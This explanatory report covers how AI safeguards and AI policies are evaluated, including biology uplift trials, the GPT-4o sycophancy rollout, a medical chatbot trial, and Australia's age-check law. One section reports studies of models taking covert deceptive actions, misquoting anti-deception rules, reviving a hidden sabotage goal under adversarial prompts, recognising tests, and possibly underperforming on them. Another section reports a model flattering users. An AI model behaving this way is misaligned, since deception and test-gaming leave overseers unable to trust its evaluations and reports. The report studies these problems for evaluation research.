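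A developer can argue that a model is safe without relying on safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two ways to do this: showing that the model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards, or making society more resilient, for instance by securing critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, resilience reduces the damage from each successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds, but doesn't change how hard it is to evade safeguards.

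### A trial in a real laboratory

The success curves are the hardest inputs to obtain. A randomised trial can help, because chance decides which participants get the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

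From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes closest to comparing the "no AI" and "without safeguards" curves.

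Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit from AI, but the results are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the rate they observed without AI.

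There were signs of a smaller benefit. More people succeeded at growing cells with AI than without it (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference just missed statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have had no effect or made success somewhat less likely. That possibility is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the label "uplift", which implies an improvement before a trial has shown one.

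Applying a ratio of 1.42 to the worked example would raise expected successes from 0.07 to about 0.10, with a range from 0.05 to 0.18. Perfect safeguards would then prevent only about 0.03 successes a year, or 0.11 at the top of the range, compared with 0.35 in the example. The example's sixfold increase for unprotected AI is far above anything the trial supports for mid-2025 models.

However, the calculation uses success at a typical laboratory task in place of success at causing harm. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. The trial also recorded when participants succeeded, but only over eight weeks, or about 156 hours in the laboratory, so it covers just the start of the success curve, which runs to six months in the worked example.

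### How well experts guess

Without trials, developers have to rely on expert judgement, and this trial offered a rare chance to check it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%.

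A safety case based on the median forecast would have overstated how much these models helped. That is the safer error for a release decision, but it would also have exaggerated the value of safeguards. This was only one trial with small groups, so it doesn't establish that experts always err this way.

Parry and colleagues also asked how laboratory success relates to actual harm. Respondents imagined a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold difference. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The smaller increase in risk makes sense because the forecast also covered accidents, which helping novices would do little to change. These are opinions about an imaginary result, but they are among the few numerical estimates of how laboratory success translates into harm.

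### What the trial means for newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Models have improved since the study, and people have probably become better at using them. The result for the internet-only group should stay accurate for longer than the result for the AI group. It provides a measured starting point for the "no AI" curve, which experts had disagreed about widely.

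There is specific evidence that the AI result is out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Many participants in the AI group had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 participants in that group as requesting the right materials, and because only 12 of them completed the task, manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did.

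Choosing the fragments is a purely computational problem, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift, but they did not run one. Some of the participants who chose the wrong fragments might have failed in the lab even with the right ones.

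AI already helped novices a lot on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants were not getting the models' full benefit. A developer who applied this ratio to physical work would have overestimated the danger in 2025, but the difference in benefit between the two kinds of task may shrink as the models' advice improves.

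Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 153-person trial for evidence on novices' physical laboratory work. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the result of a repeat in 2026. The forecasters' median estimate for the AI group was only 7%, but they made their predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis.

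The trial was also too slow to keep up with new models. According to a post by one of its researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released four new leading models. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. This would work only if developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models.

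Another option is to compare two generations of AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That figure doesn't apply to biology, but the unit is useful because it measures how far a better model shifts the curve to earlier times. The uplift model measures the delay from safeguards in the same way, as a shift of the curve to later times.

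### Why developers need to report results with and without safeguards

The worked example also shows why one test result is not enough. If a company reports only the 0.18 successes with safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or the model is just not very capable. They also can't tell how bad things would get if the safeguards failed. Reporting only the 0.42 successes without safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be, but not whether the safeguards work.

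Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most developers reported results only with safeguards or only without them. OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3.5 that rarely refused but had not published results with safeguards. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but not without them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model. These models are old, and the comparison describes reporting practices in mid-2025.

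Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry questions and then on dangerous requests based on those questions, to show what combining the two results adds. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied with less than 15%, but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Refusal rates alone would have made o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet look similar, although a jailbreak of o1 would have given an attacker access to more knowledge. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a substitute. They stress that the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation.

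Ideally, a trial would have three groups: one without AI, one with an unprotected model and one with the protected product. Hong and colleagues had only the first two, so their trial cannot measure how much harm safeguards prevent. Adding the third would require many more people. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. If safeguards brought the 10% down to 7%, detecting that difference would take about 1,350 per group. Counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues also did, would reduce these numbers because more people complete those steps than the whole task. But researchers would then have to estimate how much each step contributes to the final harm.

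## Why can a safeguard pass its tests and then fail in use?

A large, well-designed trial can still give the wrong answer about whether a safeguard works in everyday use. The test may measure the wrong thing, the model may behave differently because it detects the test, or the people using the model may change the result. Sometimes developers know too little about the setting to design a useful test.

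### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

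The update had gone through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it measured | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which no test tracked |
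| Small live trial (A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model's behaviour felt right to experienced staff | Some testers said it felt slightly "off" |

OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few experts. It released the update because users in the live trial had liked it, but later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to overrule its human testers on the basis of automated tests and the live trial.

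However, the testers' warning was vague. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A company that held back every update that a tester found slightly off would release very few. OpenAI's more avoidable mistake was its earlier failure to add a test for sycophancy to the release process, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's rules for model behaviour discourage it.

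The live trial could not fill that gap because it measured whether users approved of the answers. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A model trained partly to win approval is likely to do well in a test of approval. Enrolling ten times as many users would have made the result more precise but would not have revealed the problem.

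OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the live trial looks good, and to let volunteers try some updates first. The sycophancy test covers a problem the company now knows about, but another problem that nobody measures could reach users in the same way. For example, chatbots' safeguards are weaker in long conversations, which a test made of single questions would miss. OpenAI admits that its tests will not catch everything and that it also relies on real use to find problems. Finding the sycophancy this way took about two days, but the flattery was visible to ordinary users. A rarer or less obvious harm could go unnoticed for much longer.

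### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of the right behaviour can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. This is a particular problem for research on scheming, where a model pretends to follow its developers' aims while pursuing others. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training to prevent scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises the results.

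The researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

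The improvement was much smaller on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two reductions are not directly comparable, because these conversations involved simpler deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, and the researchers measured it differently. OpenAI does not fully understand why this reduction was smaller, but names evaluation awareness as a possible reason.

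To check whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. Both the training against scheming and ordinary training to improve the models' abilities made the models more aware of being tested.

Training can appear to reduce misbehaviour when it only makes a model better at recognising tests. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it does not recognise the test and in 1% when it does. Training has no effect except to raise the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test from 20% to 80%. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, but the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise.

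The whole reduction for o3 would be hard to explain by test awareness alone. If the training had no effect on unrecognised tests, the rate of covert actions in those tests would still be at least 13%, because awareness can only have lowered the original average. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4%, the model would have had to recognise the test in about 97% of runs. This calculation treats all the environments alike. If most covert actions happened in a few environments, the model would have needed to recognise only those.

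The training also left some failures in place. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that models sometimes acted covertly while correctly citing the rules against it, and sometimes misquoted the rules to justify deception. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal to sabotage a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later safety training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In another, they took a safety-trained model and trained it further, rewarding only performance, and its deceptive actions increased again. A good test result therefore applies to the version that researchers tested, and further training can undo the improvement.

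### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, included both chats and long coding sessions by AI agents. For each model, the researchers chose up to five questions that best drew out its judgement. One question was whether the interaction seemed to have emerged naturally or looked planned.

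Each model's score is its AUROC, which is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each family of commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

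Part of the score may reflect the mix of agent and chat transcripts. Agents produced about 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the test ones, so a model that labelled every agent session "real" and every chat "test" would score about 0.60. That is still well below the lowest score in the study.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. They did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, but there is evidence of both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on current models.

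A model that detects it is being tested can look either more or less dangerous than it is. It may break a rule in a simulation because nothing real is at stake, in which case the test overstates the danger. It could also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that such abilities could therefore go undetected, since models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

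### Tests built from real use

One response is to build tests from real conversations, which should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* argues that these tests are better than conventional ones at finding new kinds of misbehaviour and estimating how often they will occur. Conventional tests may cover too few of the ways people use a model. The paper still recommends them for stress-testing and for very rare but serious failures, which a sample of ordinary conversations would probably miss.

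A simple way to build such a test is to take a real conversation, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write it. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the old model. In their experiments, every model rated real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models. The model that had taken part in the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Replacing up to nine messages at the end made little difference. How much a rebuilt conversation looks like a test can therefore depend on which model wrote its earlier replies.

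Li and colleagues recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one under test. That solves only part of the problem, because the user's messages in a recorded conversation are fixed. A real user who received a different answer early on would probably have replied differently.

Developers can also build tests from past failures. After incidents involving a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the failures into new tests. The company reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour once it was back in use. Most tests lack this link between better results and safer use, though the evidence for it here comes from the developer's own account. The method also requires a failure first, so it cannot replace tests for harms that are unacceptable even once.

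### People who use the model

The largest gap between a test and supervised use appeared in a randomised medical trial. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied whether language models help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

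The researchers also tested the models without human participants. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release on the trial, gives the results.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People without a model | At least as good | At least as good |

The first two rows show that testing the models alone was a poor predictor of how well people would do with them. People using the models scored about 60 percentage points lower than the models alone at naming the condition, but only about 12 points lower at choosing what to do, such as calling an ambulance. The models alone were not very good at that second task, so better communication would not have been enough to make them reliable advisers.

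People with access to a model did no better than people using their usual resources. A developer that tested only the model would have found a high score for medical knowledge and missed the lack of benefit.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems. People often did not know what information the model needed, small changes in wording led to very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that people struggled to tell apart. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, gives an example from the roughly 30 conversations the researchers examined closely. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who mentioned the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache was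 told to lie down in a dark room.

The trial doesn't fully reproduce real use. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, pointed out that participants asked about invented illnesses and might behave differently with their own. People in real pain may describe it better, or they may panic and describe it worse. The models were also old by the time the results appeared. OpenAI told reporters that its current models are significantly better at health questions, citing internal data on how often they make common mistakes.

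That reply addresses only part of the finding. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which would help with the first problem, but only another trial with people, not internal data on the model's mistakes, could show whether users now make better decisions. A safeguard that tells users to seek urgent help also needs a trial with people, because it has no effect if the user leaves out the symptom that should trigger it.

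### Developers who cannot check their controls

AI agents make the gap between tests and use harder to measure because each one works with different tools, data and permissions. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team. All of them had worked on the risks of an agent meant for users, and each mapped one such risk during the interview, with its causes, its consequences and the controls the team had tried.

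The developers had plenty of controls. Some required a person to approve important actions, some restricted the agent's tools, and 14 of the 35 developers described checking whether the agent had done its task correctly. But they lacked reliable ways to find out whether a control reduced the risk after deployment. Ten had trouble even assessing the risks. One developer of a legal agent could hardly say which answers were correct, and another developer could not get enough realistic examples from a client. Some worried that standard tests would miss unexpected events in a live system.

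Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many teams use a second language model to check the first, and the checker can give different results for similar cases. The team then has to validate two unpredictable systems. Fifteen developers said they had limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built, so a control could fail in a component whose owner did not see fixing it as urgent.

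Fifteen developers restricted their agents' behaviour with fixed workflows, predetermined responses or limits on output. This probably makes test results more reliable, because the agents have fewer ways to behave differently in use. But it also makes them less useful, and 12 developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and maintaining performance.

All 35 participants worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues warn against treating them as representative of the industry. The counts include only people who raised a subject in an open conversation, so they may understate how many had the problem. Since the researchers chose people with experience of reducing risks, less experienced teams may well find it even harder.

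### Describing the setting before testing

A safeguard can pass its tests and then fail in use partly because developers cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call existing methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on its prompts and on the tools and other systems connected to it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list ways somebody could misuse their system.

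*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that an organisation about to adopt a tool write down what it knows about its own setting before choosing any test. The organisation first asks managers, staff and the people affected what matters to them. It then turns their concerns into things it can observe and records the result in a "Context Brief". The brief also states which questions a laboratory test can answer and which require watching the tool in use.

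In one example, a railway company wants to use AI to rank job applicants. Testing the ranking alone would not show staff whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, or whether recruiters are losing skills by relying on it. Nor would it show that busy recruiters may look only at the top names, so a small difference in scores could decide who gets an interview. Bias can also return in a live pilot after developers have corrected it in testing.

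This is a proposal with an invented example, and Holmes and colleagues do not test whether writing such a brief improves an organisation's decisions. The brief could also become another document nobody uses. Its main attraction is that someone would have to ask, before release, what the tests leave out. Asking that at OpenAI in April 2025 might have led to a test for sycophancy.

### Field tests

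In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that combines laboratory tests with observation of people using AI. It has three levels. Model testing checks what an application can do, red teaming has testers try to make it break its rules, and field testing examines what happens when people use it in ordinary ways. The pilot used three deliberately low-risk tasks, including discussing television series without giving away the plot.

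Testing the same application at all three levels helps to locate a failure, which a single test score cannot do. If the application passes the model test but people get poor results from it in the field, the cause may lie in how they use it, as in the medical trial. If it fails only under red teaming, ordinary users may be fairly safe even though a determined attacker can defeat the safeguard.

Field tests have their own weaknesses. Participants know they are taking part in a test, and a pilot with harmless tasks cannot show how people behave when their health or money is at stake. A small test is also likely to miss rare harms. If a serious failure occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in a field test of 1,000 conversations. At the same rate, a service with 500 million weekly users would have about 50,000 such failures a week, even if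 each user had only one conversation.

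## How can an AI policy be tested before and after it takes effect?

A law's success depends on the companies that must obey it, the agency that must enforce it, and any technology it requires. Governments can test some of these parts before adopting the law. Researchers can measure its effect on harm only afterwards, and they need something to compare the results with.

### Before adoption

Officials can rehearse a policy in a simulation exercise, where they and company staff respond to a fictional event. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had more than 50 experts from government and industry work through an imaginary security incident involving AI. It used this exercise and a later one to write a playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. A rehearsal can expose practical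 problems, such as two agencies each expecting the other to take charge. But it can't show whether a company would share embarrassing information in a real incident, when its lawyers are worried about lawsuits.

If a law will rely on a particular technology, the government can commission a trial of that technology. Testers run the available products on a sample of people or content and measure how often the products make mistakes, how long they take and how easily someone can fool them. The results show whether companies could comply with the law, but not whether they will. Australia held such a trial of age checks before its minimum age for social media took effect.

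A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a real product under relaxed rules. A company or public body brings its system and a testing plan, and the regulator explains how the law applies. The EU's AI Act protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The usual result is a report on what the participants learned. For example, Norway's data protection authority worked with the country's welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. They concluded that the agency could probably use such a tool to support its caseworkers, but that its legal right to train the tool on past claimants' data was uncertain. Findings like this help legislators spot unclear rules early. However, volunteers working closely with a regulator are a poor guide to how other organisations will behave.

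### After adoption

In a staged introduction, a government applies a policy to some places or companies first, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Ideally, the order is random. Researchers take the same measurements in every group and estimate the policy's effect from the difference between the early and late groups. The EU introduced its AI Act in stages, with bans on certain uses from February 2025 and duties for developers of general-purpose models from that August. The stages gave companies time to prepare, but each one applied to the whole EU at once, so researchers had no waiting member states to use for comparison. Even a well-designed staged introduction can't measure long-term effects, because the comparison ends when the last group joins.

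Without staging, researchers can still compare places that have a law with places that don't. Suppose that reports of some AI harm fall from 100 to 70 per million people in a state with a new law, and from 100 to 85 in a neighbouring state without one. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(70 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −15

Reports fell by 30 per million after the law took effect, but they would probably have fallen by 15 without it, so the law prevented an estimated 15 reports per million. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

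A difference-in-differences estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, reports would have changed by the same amount in the state that passed it and the comparison state. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the two states moved together in earlier years. If reports in the state with the law were already falling faster by 10 per million a year, the law may account for only 5 of an estimated reduction of 15 per million. The estimate can also be too low if a company responds to one state's law by changing its product everywhere, because that reduces harm in the comparison state too.

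Changes in reporting can be even more misleading. Suppose people in both states originally report half of all incidents, so 100 reports mean 200 incidents. If the law also creates a complaints hotline and the reported share rises to 70%, the 70 reports afterwards mean only 100 incidents, while the neighbour's 85 still mean 170. The law has prevented 70 incidents per million, far more than the reports suggest. But if companies respond by making complaints harder to file, and people report only 41% of incidents, the same 70 reports mean about 170 incidents. That is as many as in the neighbouring state, so the law has prevented none.

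Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let economists study the effects of a real policy. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Using a related method, they found that the ban increased the use of tools for getting around internet blocks. The study did not measure whether the ban protected anyone's privacy, which was the regulator's reason for imposing it.

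In a covert compliance test, someone poses as an ordinary user and records how often a company does what the law requires. For instance, a tester might upload AI-generated images to see whether a platform labels them. The test doesn't rely on the company's own account, but because it is scripted, it can't show how often real users encounter the failures it finds.

An audit of the enforcing agency starts with its complaint records and case files. New York's state comptroller, for example, examined how New York City enforced its law on automated hiring tools. Auditors can repeat some of the agency's checks and find violations it missed, but they can't tell from the files how much harm better enforcement would have prevented.

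### What Australia's trial of age checks measured

Australia's minimum age for social media has gone through several of these tests. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

The Australian government funded a trial of age-checking technology that covered more than 60 products from 48 vendors (Australian Government, *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*). Some products check identity documents, some infer age from existing information about the user, and others estimate it from physical features, usually the face. The main report, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), concluded that age checks can be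 done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively".

The error rates for face scans qualify that conclusion. For the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), testers scanned school students and "mystery shoppers" whose ages they knew. The best systems were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. That is impressive for a guess from a photograph, but many children are within two years of the age limit. The table shows six providers' combined results for deciding whether someone was at least 16.

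| True age | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | |
| 13 | 38% | |
| 14 | 59% | |
| 15 | 73% | |
| 16 | | 14% |
| 17 | | 9% |
| 18 | | 2% |

If equal numbers of 13-, 14- and 15-year-olds each took one scan, about 57% would pass. The table also overstates the technology's performance across all vendors, because the testers left out two providers with consistently poor results. The rejection rates are uncertain too, because the accompanying text gives 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, both well below the table's figures, without explanation.

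The Age Check Certification Scheme argues that testing a face scan at an exact age limit misunderstands what the technology can do. It recommends a buffer, so that a platform accepts people who look clearly old enough, rejects those who look clearly too young, and asks the rest for other proof, such as an identity document. For a limit of 16, wrong acceptances became very rare only at an estimated age of 19 or 20. A buffer that wide would send most 16- and 17-year-olds to the second check, so the platform would lose much of the convenience of face scans.

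The government nevertheless announced that the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians" from unsuitable content. The trial had measured whether products could judge age, not whether children saw less harmful material. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*, the chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia says he resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over its preliminary report. The group thought the evidence contradicted some of that report's claims.

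### What happened once the rules applied

Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026 and another 310,000 by early March, according to *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban*, a Millennium Post article on the regulator's first detailed compliance report. These numbers are a poor measure of how many children lost access, because one child can have several accounts and can open new ones.

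The regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the rules and again about three months later (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch many videos without an account or use someone else's.

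About 13% of all the children surveyed had an account before the rules and none afterwards, while 5% had gained one. eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account why. They could give several reasons:

- The platform had not asked them to confirm their age (50.2%).
- Their account listed an age of 16 or above (37.1%).
- The platform's check had got their age wrong (18.2%).
- They had used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's identity document (12.0%).
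- A parent had helped them get around the check (10.9%).
- They had opened a new account after losing one (8.5%).
- They had used a VPN, which can hide a user's location (7.4%).

Most of these children had not needed an elaborate trick. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a covert test in July 2026 by people who had helped design the country's age-check regime. They opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. The test shows that a false birth date is often enough to open an account, but not how many such accounts the platforms later detect from a user's behaviour.

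A commercial survey described in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) also points to low coverage. Only 31% of children had had their face scanned for an age check, and close to half of those said they had passed as older than 16. If both figures are right, a scan correctly identified only about one child in six as too young. The pass rate is not far from the trial's 57%, although the children's ages and the products differed. The trial's results seem to have been a fairly good guide to the scans' accuracy, but they couldn't show how rarely platforms would use them.

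The regulator also found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. Retries raise the chance of passing, as they do with jailbreaks. A 14-year-old with a 59% chance of passing once would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of three attempts if the attempts were independent, and a child can change the lighting or put on make-up between scans. By the end of March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible violations and had fined none of them.

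### Did children use social media less?

The drop in accounts in eSafety's survey doesn't measure the law's effect, because the survey covered only children under 16 and had no comparison group. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, and social media use normally rises with age, so the law may have prevented more accounts than the drop suggests. But some children may have been reluctant to admit to an account that the platform was supposed to remove, which would exaggerate the drop.

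*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used a comparison group. The study surveyed 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Comparing the changes, as in the invented example, gives an apparent reduction of 18 percentage points.

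That would be a large effect, but the assumption of parallel trends is doubtful. Turning 16 may bring more freedom or a new phone, so the older group's use might have risen faster even without the law. Use among 12- and 13-year-olds, whom the law also covers, stayed stable.

In their main analysis, Barnes and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity to compare teenagers just below 16 with those just above it. People so close in age should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law had an effect. They found no clear jump in either daily use or time spent.

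Their study could easily have missed a moderate effect. They had planned the sample to detect a jump in daily use from 45% on one side of the age limit to 90% on the other, far more than anyone should expect from a law that platforms barely apply. Also, teenagers who had just turned 16 at the second survey had been under 16 when the rules began and might have lost an account then. If they had not yet returned to their old habits, the difference in use at 16 would understate the law's effect.

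*BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia*, a reply from AVPA, an association of age-check providers, argues that the law has not been properly tested because platforms barely used the checks. The association has a commercial interest in wider use of its members' products, but it is right that these results don't show what full compliance would achieve. They do show how the policy performed in its first months, including how platforms responded. Full compliance might also achieve less than hoped, because at the trial's error rates, scanning every 13- to 15-year-old with the cutoff set at exactly 16 would still let more than half of them through.

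The government defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A law can do some good even if many people break it, but there are signs that children may have moved to other services, which could offset part of the benefit. eSafety found that the share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and use of Pinterest, which the rules did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Among parents whose child had recently used social media, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Without a comparison group, eSafety could not tell whether the law caused these changes.

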